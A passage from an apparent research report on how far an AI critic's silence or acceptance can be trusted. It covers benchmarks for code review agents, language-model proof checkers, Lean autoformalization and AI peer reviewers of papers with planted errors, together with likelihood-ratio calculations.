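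*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests review agents on bugs that developers fixed after the faulty change had been merged. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of these bugs. GPT-5 mini found 33.7%, close to its 33.4% on the corresponding half of CRBugBench, although the set-ups differ enough that the match is partly luck. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, though the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A developer who valued those comments could easily assume that the tool would also notice a serious bug.

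The recall that matters to a maintainer depends on when the agent runs. If a human has already reviewed the change and the author has fixed the bugs found, the remaining bugs are ones that a human missed, so the relevant miss rate for Opus 5 is about 36%, not the overall 28%. The study also reports that humans and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure follows from how the researchers built the benchmark. By definition, humans caught all of one half of the bugs and none of the other, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the half they missed. The 82.1% is therefore not an estimate of the share of a project's bugs that humans and Opus 5 would catch together.

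Bugs that nobody has found yet have escaped users as well as reviewers. If they are also harder for agents, recall on them is below 64.2%, and the headline figure of 71.9% overstates it even more. Some bugs, however, stay hidden only because the faulty code rarely runs. A mistake in how a program handles 29 February can survive for four years and still be obvious to a critic that reads the line. CRBugBench contains only bugs that people found, so it can't show whether undiscovered bugs are harder for agents. But the drop between the two halves is large and appears in every model, so recall on known bugs probably overstates recall on unknown ones.

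### Why recall alone gives no likelihood ratio

Like the CriticGPT test sets, CRBugBench contains only work with a known bug, so it yields recall but no negative likelihood ratio. Without bug-free changes, it is also hard to judge the team's advice on prompts. A prompt asking for comprehensive findings raised Opus 4.8's recall by nearly six percentage points and its findings per review from about 2.8 to 4.7. The researchers matched findings only against the known bug, so nobody knows how many of the additional findings were real.

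Opus 5 missed 28% of the known bugs, but it probably returned an empty review for a buggy change much less often. It made about six findings per review, so when it missed the known bug, it had usually reported something else. The study doesn't report how often reviews were empty.

Benchmarks with matched controls measure how often a model accepts buggy code and how often it accepts correct code. Mahmud gave models correct and buggy versions of the same hardware designs, one at a time. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of the buggy designs and 98.2% of the correct ones, a ratio of 0.04. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy designs but rejected more than half of the correct ones, so its ratio was also 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 26.3% of the buggy designs and 58.8% of the correct ones, a ratio of 0.45.

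A company that already uses a review agent can do without sound controls if it counts how often the agent finds nothing. The share of silent reviews that are on buggy changes is

$$P(F\mid N)=\frac{P(F)\,P(N\mid F)}{P(N)}$$

where P(N) is the share of all reviews that are silent. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its review agent makes no comment in 29% of reviews. Suppose 20% of changes have a bug and the agent is silent on 10% of those. Silent reviews of buggy changes are then 2% of all reviews, so 6.9% of silent reviews are on buggy changes. If the agent is silent on 20% of buggy changes, the figure is 13.8%, and if it is silent on 29% of them, its silence is no evidence at all. The company would still have to estimate that rate, for example by running the agent on changes that it knows introduced bugs, and the estimate would have the same bias towards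 bugs that people can find.

### Clean controls with undiscovered bugs

A benchmark that includes sound changes needs a way to identify them. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 "clean" pull requests. A model found no requested corrections in their review history, SZZ linked no later fix to them, and human annotators checked the result. The benchmark counts any comment on a clean pull request as a false alarm, although Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SZZ may miss some latent bugs. Yang and colleagues, who claim less for their controls, pair each of 265 changes that contain a security flaw with a version in which the flaw is repaired, and point out that the repaired version may contain other flaws.

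Whether code counts as clean can also depend on when someone checks it. Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, studied 19 Apache Software Foundation projects. In one of them, BookKeeper, a researcher labelling files just after the eighth release would have marked BookieProtocol.java as free of defects in releases seven and eight. After the eleventh release, the same two versions would have been marked defective, because developers had by then found and fixed a bug that was present in both.

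Farrag's main experiment shows how much such labels can distort measured error rates. It replicates a study by Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which gave five models short programs and asked whether each program met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code. On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the supposedly correct programs with the first prompt and 60.7% with the second.

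Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, but audited the programs first. In one of the three benchmarks, the released code defined tests but never ran them. All 533 entries labelled correct had passed, and so had 252 buggy programs. Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available and excluded those whose labels disagreed with the results. The audited set has 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. It includes Java translations of some of the tasks.

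On this set, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 16.0% with the explain-and-fix prompt. They answered "yes", the null critique in this experiment, for 1.0% of the buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt and 0.8% with the explain-and-fix prompt. When asked for explanations and fixes, the models therefore raised more false alarms but caught hardly any more bugs.

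Farrag then looked for inputs that cause failures in the supposedly correct programs that models had rejected. Of the 424 programs that had passed the audit, 79 were defective. Some return wrong answers when an integer grows too large for Java to store, and 29 fail only at a numeric limit of this kind. One program is supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The main search exposed 39 of the 79 defective programs, and in 29 of those cases a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. Without the defective programs, the false rejection rate was only 3.7% with the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% with the explain-and-fix prompt.

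The 79 programs matter even more for the miss rate. Farrag removed them from the correct programs but did not add them to the buggy ones, so the 0.8% miss rate covers only planted bugs. The miss rate on the 79 can be roughly estimated from the published counts. With the explain-and-fix prompt, the models rejected programs labelled correct and supplied a fix 406 times. Farrag still considers the program correct in 121 of those cases. The other 285 rejections were of the 79 defective programs, out of about 474 verdicts the six models gave on them, so the models accepted these programs about 40% of the time. Without the 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, the rate is about 30%.

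If 10% of programs are defective and the models miss 0.8% of those, about one accepted program in 1,000 is defective. If they miss 40%, it is about one in 22. The 40% rate comes from defects that a test suite had already missed, so it would be too high for bugs in general. But it is probably too low for defects of this kind, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that at least one model had rejected. Farrag found one defective Java program that all six models had accepted with the explain-and-fix prompt, but only by trying inputs that had exposed faults in other programs. Any similar programs that this search missed are still labelled correct.

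## Language models judging mathematical proofs

Someone has to read a proof written in ordinary language and judge whether each step follows, because it can't be run like a program. Language models increasingly do this. They check each other's proofs in systems that search for new results, and developers use their verdicts as rewards in training. A model that accepts a proof has returned a null critique. How strongly this supports the proof's validity depends on how often the model accepts valid proofs and how often it accepts invalid ones.

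Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. Their test set, VerifierBench, has 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end, marked the first fatal error and any repairable errors before it, and explained what was wrong. Each critic then received only the problem and the proof, and had to decide whether the proof was valid and say why.

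One of the proofs is meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that a shortest curve would have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The expert marked this omission as a fatal error, although the theorem is true and the calculations are sound apart from a sign convention.

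### What an accepted proof is worth

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the invalid ones. Given 1,000 proofs, half of them invalid, it would accept about 395 valid ones and 134 invalid ones, so 25% of the accepted proofs would be invalid. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and 62.1% of the invalid ones, so 39% of the proofs it accepted from the same mix would be invalid. The last two columns of the table show this percentage for seven models, first when 50% of all proofs are invalid and then when 10% are.

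| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Negative likelihood ratio | Invalid share after acceptance (50% base rate) | Invalid share after acceptance (10% base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 0.34 | 25% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 0.38 | 27% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 0.40 | 29% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 0.49 | 33% | 5.2% |
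| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 0.52 | 34% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 0.54 | 35% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 0.64 | 39% | 6.7% |

The published error counts imply that slightly under half of the 888 proofs are invalid, so the 50% column roughly describes the benchmark. The 10% column applies to a source whose proofs are valid nine times out of ten. For that source, acceptance by GPT-5.5 removes almost two thirds of the risk that a proof is invalid, and acceptance by Opus 4.8 removes one third. All these ratios are far weaker than the 0.04 that Claude Haiku 5.5 reached on Mahmud's hardware designs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

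GPT-5.2 missed far fewer invalid proofs than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also rejected a third of the valid ones, so an acceptance from either model is about equally strong evidence that a proof is valid. The models rank differently when judged by their rejections. Opus 4.8's rejections are the most reliable of the seven models, although its acceptances are the least informative. If half of all proofs are invalid, 91% of those that Opus 4.8 rejects are invalid, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

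Kong and colleagues also report a stricter score, which gives a model full credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it finds the errors that the experts found. On this score GPT-5.5 gets 55.1 out of 100 for the invalid proofs. The risk that an accepted proof is invalid is still 25%, because it depends only on the model's verdicts, and a proof rejected for a bad reason is still rejected. An overseer who counted the missing 44.9 points as acceptances would wrongly put the risk at 36%. The stricter score matters when the overseer checks the model's objections, because an overseer who finds an objection baseless may dismiss it and accept an invalid proof that the model had rejected.

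The way the team chose the proofs affects all of these rates. The model Intern-S2-Preview-35B judged each candidate proof several times, and the team kept plausible proofs that received mixed verdicts. This removed proofs that were obviously wrong or obviously correct, so most critics would probably do better on an unselected sample. But the filter would also have tended to remove invalid proofs that Intern-S2 accepted on every run. An overseer should worry most about such proofs, and the benchmark may have too few of them.

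A proof is labeled valid only if the experts found neither a fatal nor a repairable error, so a critic can be marked wrong for missing a harmless slip. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 11 were mathematically correct except for a wrong reference to an earlier step. An overseer who cares only about fatal errors could therefore trust an acceptance somewhat more than the table suggests.

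Some proofs labeled correct are probably wrong, too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined olympiad-level proofs that human graders had given full marks but a model had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine were for a critical error that the graders had overlooked, nine were for a minor error, and two were nonsense. Of 20 rejections by a much smaller Qwen model, 18 were nonsense. As in Farrag's audit of code, most of the strong critic's apparent false alarms were correct. But the paper checked only disagreements, so any flawed proof that both the graders and the model passed still counts as a correct acceptance. VerifierBench could miss flaws in the same way, because its experts could see models' assessments of each proof while they worked, although they were told not to trust those assessments.

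### Which errors get through

Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 51 contained an unjustified leap, a nontrivial claim asserted without an adequate argument, often after a word like "clearly". Another 15 contained a miscalculation and 14 an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues conclude that critics struggle with failures that require scrutiny of the whole argument. The counts give this conclusion limited support because the study doesn't report how many of the 888 proofs contain leaps, so leaps may head the list only because they are common. An overseer therefore can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5.5's acceptance of a proof is better evidence against miscalculations than against leaps.

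GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it was too strict, usually about a step that mathematicians conventionally leave out. Its mistakes in both directions therefore tend to involve the same judgment about whether an omitted step is a gap in the proof or an acceptable omission. Making the critic stricter about omissions would catch more unjustified leaps but also reject more valid proofs.

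*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines the explanations that critics gave when they accepted flawed olympiad proofs. In some cases the critic copied the faulty step into its explanation and declared it valid. One proof combined inequalities in a way that doesn't work, and the critic repeated the combination without examining it. In other cases the critic filled a gap in the proof. When one proof left out part of a case analysis, the critic invented the missing justification and approved the proof. A critic could easily make this kind of mistake with the proof about the circle, because if it knows that a shortest curve exists, it can supply that fact without noticing that the proof lacks it.

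To test whether these misses reflected a lack of ability, the team had one mid-sized open model, gpt-oss-120b, critique 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs. An AI coding agent repeatedly revised the critic's instructions, aiming for a set of prompts in which at least one led the critic to the right error in each flawed proof. It ended with twelve prompts. One tells the critic to presume that the proof is wrong until it is convinced of every step. Another tells it to look for small counterexamples to each lemma. A third tells it to repair the proof and to reject the original if it needed repairs, which makes use of the critic's habit of filling gaps.

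The strictest prompt found the right error in 108 of the 140 flawed proofs, or 77%, and the twelve prompts together found it in all but three. But individual prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. An overseer who accepted only proofs that pass all twelve prompts would reject at least that share of the correct ones.

The miss rate on new proofs would probably be higher than three in 140, because the agent kept changing the prompts until they worked on these proofs. When Qwen3.5-35B used the same prompts on the same proofs, it identified 90 of the 140 errors. Naik and colleagues therefore built a more balanced version for practical use, which makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. With gpt-oss-120b, it accepted 14% of flawed olympiad proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones, so it was 0.16 times as likely to accept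 a flawed proof as a correct one. If half the proofs it checked were flawed, an accepted proof would have a 14% chance of being flawed, although the team had tuned the prompts partly on the same collection.

An overseer who picks a critic by how well it proves theorems may still get a poor judge of proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote more correct proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models). But the best prover, GPT-5.5, accepted only 53% of the valid proofs of these problems. A model's writing and checking can also be inconsistent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write proofs containing inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation.

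### Altered solutions and longer proofs

VerifierBench uses natural errors, whereas Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The errors were designed to lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme, with larger deductions for errors in steps that the rest of the proof depends on. The resulting benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 altered solutions with expert grades from 0 to 7.

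The study measures agreement between grades with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. The 14 models all stayed below 0.70, even when they had the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without these, as when an overseer has a new proof, the best model reached 0.53.

Trojan-Bench measures agreement on grades, not how often a critic detects errors. A critic could find every planted error and still score badly by deducting the wrong number of points, so the benchmark doesn't provide a likelihood ratio for an acceptance. Whether a model grades too generously or too harshly is more informative. In a detailed comparison, four models each graded every solution 16 times, and the most common grade was used. Three were too generous by between 1.4 and 2.2 points on average,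 as one would expect if they overlooked many of the planted errors. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was too harsh by 0.6 points.

The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions. Models agreed with the assigned grades somewhat better on these solutions than on the ones that people had altered. If that holds generally, a developer who tests a critic on errors planted by a model will overestimate the critic's ability.

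Errors seem to be harder to detect in longer proofs. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) took proofs of different lengths from an existing collection and changed one random line in each, for example by reversing an inequality or replacing "closed interval" with "open interval". They asked models whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer.

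Accuracy also fell on long proofs that nobody had altered, where the right answer was that there is no error, so the models were raising more objections to unaltered proofs as length increased. Some of these objections may have been justified, because the collection is noisy. On altered proofs, a model also failed if it objected to the wrong line, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to silence alone. The models date from early 2025, and current ones can probably handle longer proofs before their accuracy drops.

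Even if the critic's rates stay the same, a longer proof is more likely to be flawed after the critic accepts it, because it has more places for an error. If each line has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a ten-line proof is flawed 10% of the time and a hundred-line proof 63% of the time. With GPT-5.5's ratio of 0.34, the chance of a flaw after acceptance would be about 3.5% for the short proof and 37% for the long one. The 37% figure is somewhat too high, because some long proofs have several errors and the critic needs to notice only one.

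### Why eight acceptances are not eight tests

An overseer can respond to a high miss rate by running the critic several times, but the benefit depends on how the verdicts are combined. If a critic finds a certain gap on 30% of its runs, a majority of nine independent runs will find it only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single run. At least one of the nine will find it 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore reject a proof as soon as any run finds an error, a rule they call pessimistic verification. In their tests, majority voting barely helped.

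In the best version tested, the critic reads the whole proof, then each half separately, then each quarter, for up to seven checks, rather than repeating the same check. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, this cut GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate for flawed proofs from about 34% to 18%, and for correct proofs from 92% to 85%. If half the proofs were flawed, the flawed share of accepted proofs would fall from 27% to 18%.

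Kong and colleagues applied the simpler form of the rule to a critic they had trained on expert annotations, accepting a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 proofs held out of training, a single run accepted 23.0% of the invalid proofs and 81.4% of the valid ones. All eight runs accepted 15.0% of the invalid proofs and 79.4% of the valid ones. If the runs were independent tests with the single-run rates, all eight would accept only about eight in every million invalid proofs and 19% of the valid ones.

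The reason is that some flawed proofs are much more convincing to the critic than others. Let q be the chance that the critic accepts a particular invalid proof on one run. Even if the runs on that proof are independent of each other, the chance that n runs all accept a randomly chosen invalid proof is the average of qⁿ over all invalid proofs, and this average is never smaller than the average of q raised to the power n:

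$$P(\text{all } n \text{ accept}\mid F)=\mathbb{E}[q^{\,n}]\;\ge\;\left(\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^{n}$$

The right-hand side assumes that every invalid proof is equally convincing. The measured figures are consistent with a simple pattern in which the critic always accepts 15% of the invalid proofs and accepts each of the others on about 9% of runs. If so, the critic would catch nearly all of the others within eight runs, but it would still accept the same 15% however many more times it ran.

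At a 50% base rate, going from one acceptance to eight lowers the chance of a flaw from 22% to 16%. The seven additional acceptances multiply the odds of a flaw by only 0.67, about as much as a single acceptance by Claude Opus 4.8 does in the table above. This estimate is rough, because with 94 proofs the drop from 23% to 15% amounts to only a few proofs. The critic also had a reference solution, which an overseer of new mathematics would not have.

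Some proofs fool a model every time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested critics on 21 research-level proofs from the First Proof challenge, ten of them invalid. Over three trials, GPT-5.4 missed the flaw in an average of 2.33 of the ten invalid proofs. One of the ten, by an AI system called Aletheia, repeatedly got past all three standard set-ups in the study, including one that checked the proof sentence by sentence. Sun argues that such proofs fool critics because they present false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. If a critic lacks the knowledge to recognise a false claim, running the critic again will not help.

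Sun's own method makes the model write out every step in detail and give a proof or a precise source for each outside theorem. It rejected all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. That is encouraging, but a critic that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when prompted to find flaws or nontrivial gaps rather than to judge whether the proof was correct. But the proofs are public, and Sun suspects that Gemini's training included material about them.

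The problem gets worse when the critic is the same model that wrote the proof. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, first used one model for both jobs in separate calls, and the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, describes the extreme case, in which the prover and the verifier both accept a false lemma. It adds that a verifier which fails to break a claim "does not certify it".

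Varying the prompt helps more than repeating it. Naik and colleagues found that their set of different prompts was more accurate and more consistent than the best single prompt run twelve times, which they attribute to less correlated votes. Critics built on different models may share even fewer blind spots, but they can still miss the same errors.

The record of repeated acceptance is mixed. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science, three separate GPT-5.5 runs judged each submitted proof. An author read ten of the accepted proofs and found all ten correct. The chance of that result would be about 6% if a quarter of the accepted proofs were invalid, and 35% if a tenth were. So acceptance in this setting was probably stronger evidence of correctness than the 50% column of the table suggests, but ten proofs are too few to show that it was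 close to conclusive. All ten came from a process in which GPT-5.5 criticised and revised its own drafts, so fewer of them may have been flawed before they were judged.

### What a formal checker establishes

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a critic's judgment by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean. In Lean, both the precise statement of a theorem and its proof are written in code. A program checks that every inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker. The proof must be complete because Lean lets an author mark a gap with a placeholder, which produces a warning rather than an error.

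Lean practically never accepts code that fails to prove the formal statement it is checked against, so the negative likelihood ratio is practically zero and the base rate stops mattering. An overseer could accept proofs that pass Lean's check even from a source that is wrong 99% of the time. Rejection is less conclusive, since a sound argument can fail the check if someone translated it badly.

The formal statement may still differ in meaning from the one in the text. If a paper claims a theorem for all integers and the Lean file proves it only for positive integers, the checker will accept the file. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found errors of this general kind in published collections of Lean statements and tested whether language models could detect them. The models caught explicit discrepancies, such as a mismatched definition, far more reliably than subtle failures to capture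 the intended meaning. They also raised many false alarms. So if an overseer asks a model to check the translation and it reports no problem, the overseer is again relying on a critic's failure to find flaws, though now in a statement of a few lines rather than a whole proof.

Translation can also hide an error in the proof. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to competition and textbook-style problems and their proofs, then had seven models translate the results into Lean. The models often restored the original, whereas a faithful translation would have kept the error so that Lean could expose it. In one case, the edited proof had a step rewriting 4 as 5², which the model translated as 4 = 2².

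Five of the models, four theorem provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not built for translating proofs. When the edit changed a number or symbol in the proof, these five restored the original in about 90% or more of the cases where the output clearly matched either the original or the edited version. Two systems designed for translation did so in 55% to 80% of such cases. When the researchers deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion, most models usually supplied their own derivation. Naik and colleagues saw critics fill gaps in the same way, but here the gaps are filled before the proof reaches a checker whose verdict looks conclusive.

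These figures don't measure how often Lean accepts translations of flawed proofs. Gui and colleagues counted a translation as restored whether or not Lean accepted it, and many would have failed. Even on unaltered problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a fully correct translation at most about a quarter of the time. The prompts also asked for code that compiles, which encourages a model to repair a false step.

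How much a silent repair matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. If they want to know whether the theorem is true, the repair does no harm, because Lean has checked a proof of it. They only have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions are the intended ones. That check is needed because Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in most of the clear cases even when the edit was in the theorem's statement, so Lean could approve a different theorem from the one in the text. If they want to know whether the written proof is sound, perhaps because other researchers plan to reuse one of its lemmas, Lean's acceptance of a repaired version is no evidence about the step the translator replaced.

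## Scientific papers with planted errors of graded severity

No program can check a whole scientific paper the way Lean checks a proof. Software can redo the arithmetic and some of the algebra, but someone has to check whether the cited studies support the claims attributed to them and whether the abstract agrees with the results. An AI reviewer attempts all of these checks and may be much better at some than at others.

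In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured the parts separately. They planted 357 errors across 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) and had twelve systems review the altered papers.

### Planting and scoring the errors

The team made four copies of each paper. They left one unaltered and planted four errors in each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one "general" error, such as a contradiction between two sections. Each kind of error is subtle in one altered copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. Severity here means roughly how glaring an error is and is unrelated to Mayo's use of the word.

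The numerical errors illustrate the severity scale. One abstract gives the ratio between two signals from carbon monoxide gas as about 0.29 to 0.34. The subtle error changes 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract and leaves the old value in the body. Another paper describes a method about 200 times faster than its predecessor, which cuts a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The clear error changes 4 minutes to 6, which would make the method only 130 times faster. In a third paper, the blatant error is an added claim that about 40% of a family of models is physically impossible while "the remaining 75%" is acceptable.

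A language model proposed each edit, and a program accepted it only if the replaced text occurred exactly once, the citation keys stayed the same and the paper still compiled. All the papers appeared after the knowledge cut-off of every model in the study, so the reviewers are unlikely to have seen the originals in training.

Six of the twelve systems were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran once with a short, one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report and once with a detailed prompt of almost 6,000 words on how to look for each kind of error. Two more systems ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one with a short prompt and one with a detailed prompt. Both could execute code and download papers. Three systems were existing public reviewers, and the last was Skepthical, which the team built from models by three companies.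 The team froze Skepthical's configuration the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so it can't have tuned the system to those papers.

To score a review, a panel of three models from different companies read it alongside the list of planted errors and voted on whether it identified each one. If the panel was unsure, another model call decided using the full paper. The three models were unanimous in 93.5% of cases. One of the researchers also made 132 of the same decisions for a single paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts, and matched the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. On that paper, recall was 34.8% according to the panel and 31.1% according to the researcher, so the published figures may be slightly too high. The team acknowledges that one paper and one annotator provide only a limited check.

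Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that a blatant error distracts a reviewer from a subtle one in the same copy. Recall was 47% when the most severe neighbouring error was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. But every altered copy had four errors, so the study can't show how the systems would do on a paper with only one.

### Recall by severity and kind of error

The table gives the share of planted errors that ten of the systems found. All columns except the last are for the astrophysics papers.

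| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
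| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 51.1% | 40.7% | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 8.9% | 42.2% | 19.0% | 44.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
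| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

With only 15 papers per field, the totals are uncertain by about six points either way, and many of the figures for a single kind of error are uncertain by more than ten. The detector in the last row, a small open model from *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), missed more than 97% of the errors, so its failure to report an error is practically no evidence that the error is absent.

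The three systems at the top of the table found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Recall usually rose with severity, sometimes steeply. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the short prompt found 47% of the subtle numerical errors and all 15 blatant ones. If it reports no numerical error in such a paper, a blatant one is unlikely, but the odds of a subtle one fall by only about half. Its miss rate for blatant errors may not be zero, because a reviewer that misses 5% of them would still find all 15 almost half the time.

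Blatant errors are not always easy to find, however. The ten systems with non-negligible recall found, on average, only 24% of the blatant citation errors in astrophysics. One of these errors turned a published upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons into a lower limit. Systems found more of the subtle general errors than of the clear ones, because the subtle ones include typos such as "affect" for "effect". The clear ones include references to evidence that the paper never presents, which are harder to spot. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore warn against comparing severity levels across kinds of error.

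Skepthical, the best system on astrophysics, found 80.0% of the numerical errors but only 46.7% of the citation errors. When its citation check missed an error, it was usually because it had never selected the altered claim. The check selects the most important claims that rest on other papers, one for every 10,000 characters of text and at most ten, then adds up to three that look suspicious. It downloads the cited papers and has a model judge whether they support the claims. In a paper with sixty such claims, it therefore covers at most 13. Skepthical lists its verdict on each claim it checked, so an overseer can see which ones those were, but the check gives no reason to be more confident about the others.

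In the astrophysics papers, finding one planted error hardly predicted whether a system would find another in the same paper, so a sharp objection to one part is poor evidence that the reviewer read the rest closely. If misses are independent, Skepthical would miss all four errors in an altered copy of an astrophysics paper about 0.5% of the time, and Claude Code with the short prompt would do so about 25% of the time.

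### The same model with another prompt, in another field

With the same model, tools and papers, Claude Code's recall on astrophysics rose from 28.8% with the short prompt to 61.0% with the detailed one. The agent only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but with the detailed one it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics reviews to check calculations. It never downloaded a cited paper with either prompt, although it could have, and its recall on citation errors stayed low. An overseer therefore can't assume that a reviewer with access to the literature looked anything up.

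The choice of model matters as much as the prompt. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar spread on psychology papers, where individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of 100 planted errors.

With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found only 18.2% of the citation errors in astrophysics but 57.8% of those in machine learning. Skepthical's rates were much closer, at 46.7% in astrophysics and 53.3% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the citation errors by whether a reader familiar with the field could reject them without opening the cited paper, as when a paper credits a well-known method to the wrong source. Claude judged that such a reader could reject 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning and 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The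 team estimates that this difference accounts for about a quarter of the single models' improvement from astrophysics to machine learning, and attributes the rest to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better. Skepthical gains less from such familiarity because it reads the sources of the claims it checks.

This explanation is plausible, but the fields differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro the machine-learning ones, and one may have written errors that are easier to find. The machine-learning papers were also shorter, with a median of 9 pages instead of 13. No paper in either field had more than 20 pages, so recall could be lower on longer papers, as Rameshkumar and colleagues found for long proofs.

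Detection rates can differ between benchmarks even when the error types have similar names. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 in an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. It found 85.2% of the flaws planted in experiments but only 47.3% of small edits to equations, such as a flipped sign or a changed index. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 found at least 73.8% of the mathematical errors with either prompt. Some of the edits in the Nguyen benchmark may have been harmless. The team inspected 40 of its planted errors of all kinds and judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Numerical edits were among the main sources of these doubtful cases.

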